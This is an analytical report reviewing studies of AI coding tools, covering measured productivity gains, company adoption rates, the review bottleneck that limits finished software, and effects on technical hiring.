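The design avoids most of the problems of the late-2025 trial. Everyone had AI, so keen users had no reason to stay away, and nobody could withhold a task. The script's running time directly measured the quality of the work. METR counted only the time people spent actively working, not the time they spent waiting for an agent.

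Participants with the newer model were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the two models came out less than ten months apart, and both are newer than anything in Demirer and colleagues' data. If ordinary software work had sped up as much, studies that end in 2025 would be seriously out of date. But speeding up a script suits AI unusually well, because an agent can measure each attempt and try again without asking anyone. METR also published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main papers.

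Researchers could chain several such trials together to estimate the gain over working without AI. If people work 1.2 times as fast with one model as without AI, and 1.5 times as fast with a second model as with the first, then they work 1.8 times as fast with the second model as without AI. The trials would all have to use similar tasks, and the first would still need people willing to work without AI.

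### Errors in the other direction

Some of the same studies are also likely to exaggerate the gains, because companies that adopt AI early tend to have been doing well already. Kharazian found that companies adopting AI were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than others. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, companies that later bought Copilot were two and a half times as large as those that didn't, and their workforce had grown by 10.3% between 2021 and 2022, compared with 5.0% at the others.

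A difference-in-differences study removes the effect of a company's size if size stays fixed, but it doesn't remove the effect of faster growth. For example, Raymond and Dillon's simple comparison linked Copilot with 1.8% more software engineers, but the number of engineers had been rising before the companies adopted it. When Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews instead, they found that hiring fell.

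A similar error can arise when individual programmers adopt a tool at the start of a busy spell. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by choosing comparison programmers who had opened a pull request on the matching date. They also checked two non-AI tools, GitHub's paid subscription and a type of file used for packaging software. Adopting either had very little effect on activity, so busy spells probably explain only a small part of the gains they attribute to AI.

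The paper's averaging method may matter more. It averages each programmer's percentage change. In an example from the paper, one programmer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average change is 55%, but the two programmers together make only 11% more commits. (The paper gives 5% instead of 11% because it divides the average increase by the combined total.) AI raised commits by a larger percentage among less active programmers, so total output probably grew by less than the headline figures. Longer code and smaller pull requests can inflate the counts further.

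Whether the errors cancel depends on how large the true gain is. In the earlier example, half the engineers at the adopting company and a quarter of those at the comparison company use a tool. Suppose the adopting company's output would have grown 5% more than the other's even without AI.

| Gain for each user | True average gain at adopting company | Measured gain if both companies use AI | Measured gain if the adopter was also growing 5% faster |
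|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

AI use at the comparison company hides part of the tool's gain, while the adopter's faster growth adds about five percentage points to the estimate regardless of the gain's size. The study therefore underestimates the gain if the tool helps its users a lot and overestimates it if the tool helps only a little. So a small measured effect at a company that was already growing quickly does not necessarily mean the true effect is large.

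## How far companies have taken up the tools

Small effects on productivity would be unsurprising if most companies had barely started using AI coding tools. How far they have got depends on what counts as use. A company can pay for a licence that its programmers ignore. Its programmers can use the tool now and then but write most of their code by hand, or they can give it much of their work while the company plans, reviews and tests software as before. Companies that have also changed how they plan, review and test software have gone furthest, and they should gain the most if the delay explanation is correct.

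### AI in American companies generally

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of any kind of AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed answers from November 2025 to January 2026 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted share was 50–60%.

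According to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026), 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Only 41% of the firms using AI, or about 7% of all firms, used it in information technology. That figure is a poor measure of how many firms use coding tools, because many firms have no programmers, and a software company might count its programmers under research and development.

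Other surveys give much higher figures. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares several of them, and the version here adds the employment-weighted Census figure.

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Firms using AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People in the labour force using generative AI | 41% |
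| Atlanta Fed business survey, weighted by employment | Firms using generative AI | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed business survey, weighted by employment | Firms using any AI | 78% |

Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, so the remaining gap to 78% must come from differences in the questions or in who answered. Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted replied, which still gave Bonney and colleagues about 117,000 responses. The person who fills in the form may also not know how colleagues use AI. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their tasks, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it.

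According to Census results listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), the share of US employers using AI rose steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six latest surveys. If the overall share kept rising by about eight percentage points a year, it would reach half in late 2029.

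Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by this narrower measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, but the results barely moved, reaching 25.0% by November 1.

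### Software teams

Programmers are far more likely than the average worker to use AI tools. DX's *AI-assisted engineering* found that 91% of developers at 435 companies were using AI coding tools in late 2025, and DORA, a research programme at Google, put the figure at 90%. Jellyfish's *Bridging the “AI Productivity Paradox” with Engineering Data*, based on a 2026 conference talk, reports that about 90% of software companies use them. DX and Jellyfish sell software for measuring engineering teams, and their customers are probably keener on AI than most companies. Still, the figures agree closely and suggest there was little delay in trying the tools.

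The share of code written with AI is much lower. According to Jellyfish, the median company generates 30% of its code with AI, and only a quarter of companies generate most of their code that way. Autonomous agents are less common still, and even a company at the 90th percentile uses them for only 20% of its pull requests.

DX asked developers to estimate how much of their merged code AI had written without major changes by a person. Their estimates averaged 22%. Daily users of the tools estimated 24%, while monthly users estimated just over 20%, which seems too high for such infrequent use. Some may have been using other tools privately, since DX found that developers with no recorded use of company tools still reported using AI daily or weekly. A simpler possibility is that developers don't know the share very well.

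Researchers can also check adoption in public code, without relying on data about vendors' customers or on people's memory. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Robbes and colleagues, who estimated that 22–29% of more than 120,000 projects on GitHub had adopted coding agents by February 2026. These estimates rely on traces that agents leave, such as a co-author's name on a commit, so they can miss programmers who remove the traces.

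Projects that use coding agents may use them very little. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects that had received at least one agent's pull request between May and July 2025. The median project received only one or two in those three months. In 42% of projects, fewer than 5% of contributors were involved in the agents' work. These shares understate participation because they count everyone who ever contributed to the project, including people who left years ago. The data also come from months when autonomous agents were new.

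### Light and heavy users of the same models

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to measure the use of Codex, the company's coding agent. In June 2026, only 17.3% of active users at organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks. The others had used only ChatGPT.

The researchers also counted output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. The average engineer at a customer organisation got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, five times the share at the start of the year. Yet Codex produced 88.3% of all these engineers' tokens. The two figures differ because a few engineers used Codex very heavily. If nine engineers each get one page from ChatGPT and a tenth engineer gets 100 pages from Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex has produced 92% of the pages.

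These figures leave out competing products, so an engineer who writes code with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question would appear not to use an agent.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks customer companies each month by output tokens per active user, then compares the top 10% with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In January 2026 the top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group. By June it produced 8.3 times as many overall and 11.7 times as many in information and technology.

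OpenAI earns money when customers use more tokens, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use as the mark of a leading company. A long answer can also be worth less than a short one. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so the gap widened partly because leading companies moved to agents sooner. But both groups had access to the same models, so better technology can't explain why the gap tripled.

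The share of people who use "skills" is a more useful comparison. Skills are saved instructions that an agent can follow for a recurring job, such as running particular tests before submitting a change. Writing them is a small step towards changing how a team works. Each week, 19% of active users at leading companies used skills, against 3% at typical companies.

OpenAI's own staff adopted agents much faster than its customers did. Their use in the second half of 2025 resembled that of customer organisations in June 2026, a lead of roughly six to twelve months. By March 2026 the average OpenAI engineer got more than 90% of their tokens from Codex. In departments such as legal and recruiting, the share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions.

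Few companies could easily copy OpenAI's use of the tools, because its employees have no usage limits, know the models well and can ask the people who built them for help. Johnston and colleagues didn't measure whether this use made anyone more productive. Four of the six researchers worked for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors.

### What a company has to do first

In a large company, programmers usually can't install a new tool without approval. Raymond and Dillon describe how legal, security and purchasing staff must vet the seller, check that it will protect the company's code and customer data, and negotiate a price. Companies often wait to do this until a scheduled contract review, when these staff meet anyway. By mid-2025, 62% of GitHub's large customers had bought Copilot, and those customers generally gave licences to most of their technical staff.

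Sellers add to the wait. Anthropic did not launch a version of Claude Code for large companies until August 2025, six months after the preview, and the makers of Cursor launched theirs in October. A bank that reviews its software contracts every January might approve Claude Code in January 2026, test it with a few teams until April and train everyone else by July. Even if nobody was especially slow, training would finish 17 months after the preview, and the bank's first full year of results would end in July 2027.

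DX found that 80% of developers at companies with fewer than 50 developers used AI at least weekly, compared with just over 70% at companies with 50 to 200. DX suggests this is partly because smaller companies have lighter purchasing rules and fewer old systems.

Engineers may not use a tool even after their company approves it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, as the company introduced agents that programmers control by typing commands. Microsoft gave Claude Code to selected divisions and individuals from late 2025. Its other engineers could use Copilot CLI, a similar agent from GitHub.

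Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them had. When more than a quarter of the staff under the same senior manager were using it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high as when none were. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. The study can't distinguish colleagues influencing one another from similar people working together. If colleagues do influence one another, a company with few early users could be slow to gain more, even after everyone has access.

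Engineers who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12–15% lower than those of engineers who had not used Copilot. The Copilot users may have been content with the tool they had. If so, some light use of newer tools reflects programmers' preferences and won't necessarily change with time.

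Training seems to help, though the evidence is weak. DX reports that Booking.com raised regular use from fewer than 10% of its developers to nearly 70% by focusing on training and support. Across companies, developers who felt better supported also reported faster work and more maintainable code. But developers who do well with a tool may also rate their training more highly.

Companies may then change tools and have to repeat some of these steps. Shortly after the Microsoft study's data ended in April 2026, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences within about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* introduced Claude Code in summer 2025 and dropped Cursor in February 2026. Programmers can carry over much of what they have learned, but saved instructions and security approvals may need more work.

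There is much less evidence about changes to review and testing. Raida found that a single developer usually oversaw an agent's pull request, often both reviewing and correcting the code. That suits an agent working as one person's assistant, but a company receiving hundreds of such requests would have to decide which ones need a second reviewer, which tests are enough, and what an agent may do without permission. OpenAI says leading customers set such rules but does not report how many do. The Census Bureau asks about training and workflow changes, but its questions cover all kinds of AI together, so the answers can't show how many software teams have changed their code review.

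### Which delays have mostly passed

The delay in adopting autocomplete and chat is largely over for software teams. About 90% of developers were using AI roughly three and a half years after Copilot's launch. Depth of use has also grown quickly. In Jellyfish's data, AI's median share of code was 30% about four years after the launch, whereas electric motors took about 26 years to reach a quarter of factory power.

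Companies are at an earlier stage of adopting interactive and autonomous agents. Many could not buy a suitable version until the second half of 2025, and in mid-2026 most people at OpenAI's customer organisations were not using its agent. Companies outside the software industry are further behind, and most still reported no AI use at all in autumn 2026.

Businesses continued to use AI more heavily in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users were sending three times as many requests to its large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that these requests rose 3.5 times per active user between April and November, while requests to all models rose only 1.4 times. People mostly switched to stronger models and,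 to a lesser extent, used AI more often.

Spending on AI remained uneven. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used October payment records from customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, and the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department. If only a tenth of a firm's employees are programmers, $16.32 per employee could mean as much as $163 per programmer, so the typical software team may use AI more than the median suggests. Even then, the top 1% would be spending many times as much.

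Even at a company where every programmer has an AI coding tool, shallow use could miss more than two-thirds of the possible time saving. The programmer in the Amdahl's law example spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI writes 30% of that code in a third of the usual time, it saves 2.4 hours, or 6% of the week. If it wrote all the code that fast, it would save eight hours, or 20%. This is a rough calculation, and the true loss is probably smaller because programmers are likely to have started with the code that AI writes best.

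The calculation also counts the remaining 70% of code as work that programmers have not yet given to AI. They may have tried AI on some of it and stopped because the results were poor, which would support the view that the gains are overrated. OpenAI's engineers show that programmers can route nearly all their AI use through an agent, but not how much of a bank's or a retailer's code would be worth giving to AI.

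## Whether extra code becomes shipped software

Programmers with AI coding tools write far more code, but only part of the increase reaches users. Two large studies measured how much. Demirer and colleagues tracked individual programmers' public work on GitHub and found 30% more releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied whole companies and found no clear increase in finished work.

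### Individual programmers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of each generation of tool separately. Activity jumps in the first weeks as people try out a new tool, so the researchers prefer their estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
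| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

Adding up the row for commits gives the study's headline results of about 40% for autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three. (Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rounded figures.)

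Adding the columns gives only an approximate total, because they describe different people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and had been making about 18 commits a week, while those who adopted agents in 2025 had been making about six. For releases, compounding the two gains gives 33%, which is close to their sum.

The 20% rise in releases for interactive agents is an average across tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code (95% interval from about 17% to 41%). They barely changed among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent (+1%, from −15% to +17%) or OpenAI's Codex (0%, from −8% to +9%). Claude Code may have been the better tool. Its users work by typing commands, so they may also have been more skilled programmers who would gain more from any tool. The study can't separate these explanations.

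The study gives no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves. If an agent's work helps its user publish more often, the extra releases appear in the column for interactive agents, because that column covers the same people.

Commits jumped immediately after adoption, while releases rose gradually. Software can take months to go from first draft to release, so, as Quartz (2026) points out, the study can't fully show whether the gap between commits and releases is permanent or partly a lag.

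### Where the low elasticity comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25 using only the autocomplete column. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between. The researchers start with the 228% increase in lines and apply their pass-through formula once for each of the five later stages. They then find the values of θ and σ that bring the predictions closest to the measured gains.

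A lower θ makes the gain shrink faster at every stage. The value of σ determines where most of the loss occurs. Every stage keeps the same fraction of the gain, measured in logarithms, if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, most of the loss occurs at the first stage. The table shows the predictions for the researchers' values and for the best fit with σ held at 1.

| Stage | Measured gain | θ = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | θ = 0.44, σ = 1 |
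|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 69% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 2% |

The measured gain falls steeply from lines of code to files, then more slowly. A model with σ = 1 can't reproduce this pattern and would leave almost none of the gain by release.

The result depends heavily on the number of lines of code, the least reliable measure. If autocomplete made the code for each job twice as long, the real increase in code would be 64% instead of 228%, the first drop would be much smaller, and a σ of 1 would fit the other figures better than 0.25 does. Demirer and colleagues reply that padding shouldn't be a problem because programmers accept or reject every autocomplete suggestion, but a programmer can accept a long suggestion where a short one would do. The researchers call the model highly stylised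 and treat the estimate as suggestive.

The estimate also fits autocomplete much better than agents. With θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, the formula predicts that an unlimited supply of code would raise pull requests by 20% and releases by 9%. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Either agents also help at later stages, which is Demirer and colleagues' interpretation, or the formula underestimates the effect of extra code. In both cases, the limit on autocomplete's gains doesn't apply to newer tools.

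### More apps, but no more use

Because a release is worth little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores up to spring 2026, excluding apps made by the largest technology companies.

| Store | New apps per month before | New apps per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 |
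| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |

The rise in Apple's store fits the spread of agents well, because it began in 2025 and sped up in 2026. The trends for Google Play and Chrome extensions are harder to interpret. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, from more than 120,000 a month in 2020, and Google also removes many apps. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before the first interactive agents. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

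To measure use, the researchers then added up the downloads, or for Apple the ratings, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Total use was flat in the Apple and Google stores and fell in Chrome's, where it had already been falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

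More new apps than before are probably finding a small audience, even though a smaller share of them do. The share that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number that reach it still rises if the total grows by more than half, and Apple's monthly total at least doubled. The figures therefore don't establish Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. They reason that if the new apps suited some people better than existing ones, more of them would have found at least a small audience.

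Flat use could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have limited time and rely on the same search rankings to find apps, no matter how many are published. Either way, a developer who publishes twice as many apps to the same total audience has not doubled the value of their work.

### Whole companies

Chen and Stratton measured finished work inside companies using data from Jellyfish, whose software connects to a company's code storage, calendars, staff records and AI tools. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 companies and about 300 million recorded events from January 2021 to March 2026.

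The data also include records from Jira, a program in which teams list their issues. An issue is complete when customers or staff are using the resulting work. Teams group related issues into "epics", each a whole project or feature. Completed issues and epics are closer than pull requests to what a company wants from its programmers.

Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI tools with others that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that when a company adopts the tools depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast the company is growing. They estimated the effects of agents separately from those of assistants (autocomplete and chat).

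| Change after a company adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not clearly different from zero | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not clearly different from zero | +23% |
| Issues and epics completed | No clear change | No clear change, and at most +12% |

To check whether teams were taking on larger issues, Chen and Stratton trained a machine-learning model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change after companies adopted AI, which makes larger issues an unlikely explanation.

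Companies might also have produced the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this in total employment, and their estimate for agents excludes a fall of more than 2.9%. For engineers alone, they can exclude only a fall of more than 13.8%. If completed issues rose by the full 12% and the number of engineers fell by the full 13.8%, each engineer would complete 30% more issues. Both estimates are close to zero, so this is an extreme case, but the data can't exclude a sizeable gain per engineer.

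### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ more in the size of the initial gain than in the share of it that reaches finished work. For interactive agents on GitHub, a 65% rise in pull requests came with a 20% rise in releases, just under a third as much. If the same ratio held at Chen and Stratton's companies, a 23% rise in pull requests would mean about 7% more completed issues. Their estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 7% from zero, so the lack of a clear effect on finished work is compatible with the GitHub results.

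Most of the difference in the initial gain probably comes from which people each study included. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using a tool, while Chen and Stratton measured everyone at a company that had adopted one, including engineers who never used it. Chen and Stratton give this as the likely reason for their lower figures.

The GitHub study also gives occasional programmers the same weight as busy ones. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers but by only 62% among the most active, who are more like full-time engineers at a company. If a third of a company's engineers used an agent and each made 62% more commits, the company would make about 21% more, close to the 20% that Chen and Stratton found.

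The same arithmetic doesn't work for lines of code, because a third of 741% is still far above 30%. Many public projects are new, and an agent can fill an empty project with thousands of lines in an afternoon. Engineers at companies mostly change existing code that their colleagues depend on.

Public code is also only part of what programmers write. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues' method identified 24% of the people using autonomous agents. The rest presumably used them only on private projects. Public work made up 73% of agent use among the people identified, so the study's data represent those programmers fairly well but may reveal little about the others.

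The finished product of a small public project is a release, which the owner can publish alone at any time. A company's issue is complete only after colleagues have reviewed the work and put it into use, so it can be delayed at more stages.

### What happens in review

Chen and Stratton found that at the companies that adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. They conclude that code review is the bottleneck.

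More pull requests would naturally lengthen the review queue, but volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers sent more of them back. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. That suggests the drafts were worse. Some companies may also have tightened their approval rules after service failures, which would also lead to more requests for changes.

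Lower-quality code makes a review bottleneck much worse. Suppose a team reviews 100 pull requests a week at half an hour each, and 20 of them need changes and a second half-hour review. Review takes 60 hours. If coding agents raise the number of pull requests to 123 and the share that need changes doubles to 40%, review takes 86 hours, which is 43% more time for 23% more pull requests. If the team still has only 60 hours for review, it finishes fewer pull requests than before.

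The bottleneck and overrating explanations overlap here. A pull request that needs an extra round of corrections represents less progress than one that doesn't, so the 23% increase overstates how much more work the engineers had done.

Some of the delay comes from slow code review rather than from AI. Pipeline Mag recounts Chen and Stratton's interview with a junior engineer whose project allowed only one senior colleague to approve changes. That colleague reviewed the engineer's work about once a week. Adding a second approver might double the pace of such a project, while a better model would do little to speed it up.

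*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations used AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

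Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tracked 669 developers in 103 public projects before and after the projects began using AI agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects without any agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. The developers who worked with agents wrote much longer pull request descriptions and tested slightly more, which should make reviewing easier.

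Review times alone can't show whether a team is short of reviewers, because overloaded reviewers may take longer or may look less closely and finish sooner.

### A company that ordered output to double

One company dealt with the problem mainly by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at the company, a mid-sized maker of business software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

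They succeeded in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Very little changed when the order went out, but output rose as individual developers adopted the tools, and then rose further for everyone in early 2026.

To isolate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 12%. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, the gain was about 46%. The remaining growth occurred across all developers at once, and could have come from better models and AI review or from changes unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09.

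Even the lower figure is uncertain. Productive developers may use AI more, which would exaggerate the gain from heavy use. Two other methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But AI may have made some of the code longer than necessary, and none of these checks measures the value of the additional code.

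Adoption raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI on projects about ten years old.

Pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company started using AI reviewers to cover the difference.

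| Share of pull requests | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But that measure misses hard-to-maintain code and faults that customers find months later. Pull requests written by AI also spent about 20% longer in human review than the same person's other pull requests that month.

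The company's experience shows that managers can remove much of a review bottleneck within a year if they accept fewer human checks. Most companies would find this harder, because this one had many new projects and no limit on spending. By April 2026, its Claude Code bill had reached $856 a month per developer. A bank or a hospital supplier would also take a greater risk by letting AI approve most changes. The study counts merged pull requests, so it doesn't show whether customers got twice as many improvements.

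### More months or better models

The delay explanation predicts larger gains after more months of use, but Demirer and colleagues' results for commits point to better models instead.

| Effect on commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| GitHub's interactive agent | +107% | +51% | +43% |
| Claude Code | +186% | +140% | +199% |

Autocomplete kept the same model throughout, whereas the recovery among Claude Code's earliest users coincided with the release of Opus 4.5.

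At the company that ordered its output to double, developers' gains hardly grew with the months since they adopted AI. They produced 1.32 times as many pull requests after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. Gains did grow with accumulated use, but the researchers measured use by how many lines AI had written for someone, which a person can build up quickly or slowly. AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing.

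The comparison after each model release is also weak. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the company's records don't show who used which model. If a new model helped everyone in the same month, perhaps by improving the AI reviewers, the comparison would miss it. The share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Opus 4.5 came out, which is consistent with a large effect.

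Both studies therefore suggest that months of experience add little unless people also use the tools more or get better ones. Neither shows whether companies gain from reorganising, because commits and pull requests can rise without any reorganisation.

The evidence on finished software is much more limited. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with interactive agents, so newer tools seem to help companies release more software. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages of development. But at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, agents produced far more code than assistants did, with no clear rise in completed work.

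Those companies had used agents for at most a little over a year when the August version's data ended. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version covers 655 companies up to August 2026 and still points to review as the constraint. The five extra months of data can help show whether early adopters are starting to complete more work, but even those companies had used agents for far less than the five to seven years that computers took to pay off.

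### What releases and issues leave out

Many companies update an online service several times a day and never publish a numbered release. Counting releases at these companies would show no change even if customers were getting improvements twice as fast. Completed issues are a better measure, but they cover only work that someone wrote down and approved. If managers approve 50 issues a month, a faster team may finish them early and spend the rest of the month on improvements that nobody records.

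Issue counts can also overstate what a team delivers. When an agent introduces a fault and a programmer repairs it, the team may complete two issues and leave customers no better off. At the company with the doubling order, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests at the same level of AI use. The researchers had no issue records, so they could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

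A company's choice of work also matters. Jellyfish suggests that many companies cautiously give AI low-risk jobs, such as long lists of minor bugs, instead of important new features. A company could complete more issues this way and earn almost nothing extra. Another might gain a great deal without completing more issues than before, because one of them was a feature that brought in new customers.

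## Whether the effect reaches company accounts and official statistics

A company can also benefit from coding tools by producing the same software with fewer people. Its count of releases or completed issues would stay the same, so the gain could appear only in its hiring, its revenue per employee or economy-wide productivity figures.

### Fewer new engineers

The most careful evidence on hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon, who used LinkedIn work histories to count staff, new hires and departures at 5,425 large GitHub customers. As described earlier, their method relies on the timing of contract reviews, which raised the share of companies with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points within a year.

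Twelve months after a review, technical hiring was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Raymond and Dillon attribute the whole fall to the companies that bought Copilot because of the review, which implies that those companies made 36% fewer technical hires. They found no detectable change in departures, so companies apparently left posts unfilled instead of dismissing people.

| Group | Estimated change in hiring | 95% interval |
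|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −36% | −65% to −3% |
| Software engineers | −35% | −67% to −0.4% |
| Junior software engineers, relative to senior ones | −45% | −85% to −1% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | No detectable change | – |

Every interval in the table nearly reaches zero, so the pattern across jobs is more persuasive than any single figure. Hiring slowed for people who mainly write code but not for those who run servers and networks. It also didn't change for accountants or financial analysts, who can use chatbots at work but have little use for Copilot. If general cost-cutting around the time of contract reviews had caused the slowdown, hiring in those jobs should have fallen too. However, the estimated fall for a technical job with an average amount of coding was small and could be due to chance.

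A review might also affect engineers in some other way. A company already negotiating with GitHub could buy GitHub's other products or reconsider its spending on software development. Either could reduce the hiring of engineers without affecting accountants.

### Why the simple comparison gives the opposite answer

Raymond and Dillon found that companies employed 1.8% more software engineers after buying Copilot than before. The figure rose to 2.8% when they compared each company only with others in its own industry, so industry-wide growth doesn't explain the increase.

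The likely explanation is that the companies buying licences were already growing. GitHub set the review dates without knowing the companies' hiring plans, so a comparison based on those dates largely avoids this problem.

The two estimates also describe different companies. The 36% applies only to those that bought Copilot sooner because a review came up. Companies that rushed to buy it at launch might have kept hiring. The simple comparison also counts everyone employed, while the 36% estimate counts only new hires, a number that can change much faster than total employment.

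Across the whole workforce at these companies, monthly hires averaged about 2.5% of staff and departures 1.8%. At those rates, a company that starts the year with 1,000 technical staff hires 295 people, loses 216 and ends with 1,079. If it hires 36% fewer people all year, it ends with 973. If those 973 people deliver as much software as the 1,079 would have, output per person is 11% higher, but a researcher counting releases or completed issues would find no effect because total output is the same.

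The gain might not show up in staff numbers either. The company in the example has about 10% fewer technical staff than it would have had, and Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers rules out only falls of more than 13.8%. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable effect on technical headcount after a year. This is compatible with their hiring result because only about a fifth of the companies bought Copilot as a result of the review. A 10% difference at those companies would average out to about 2% across the whole group, and less if hiring slowed gradually.

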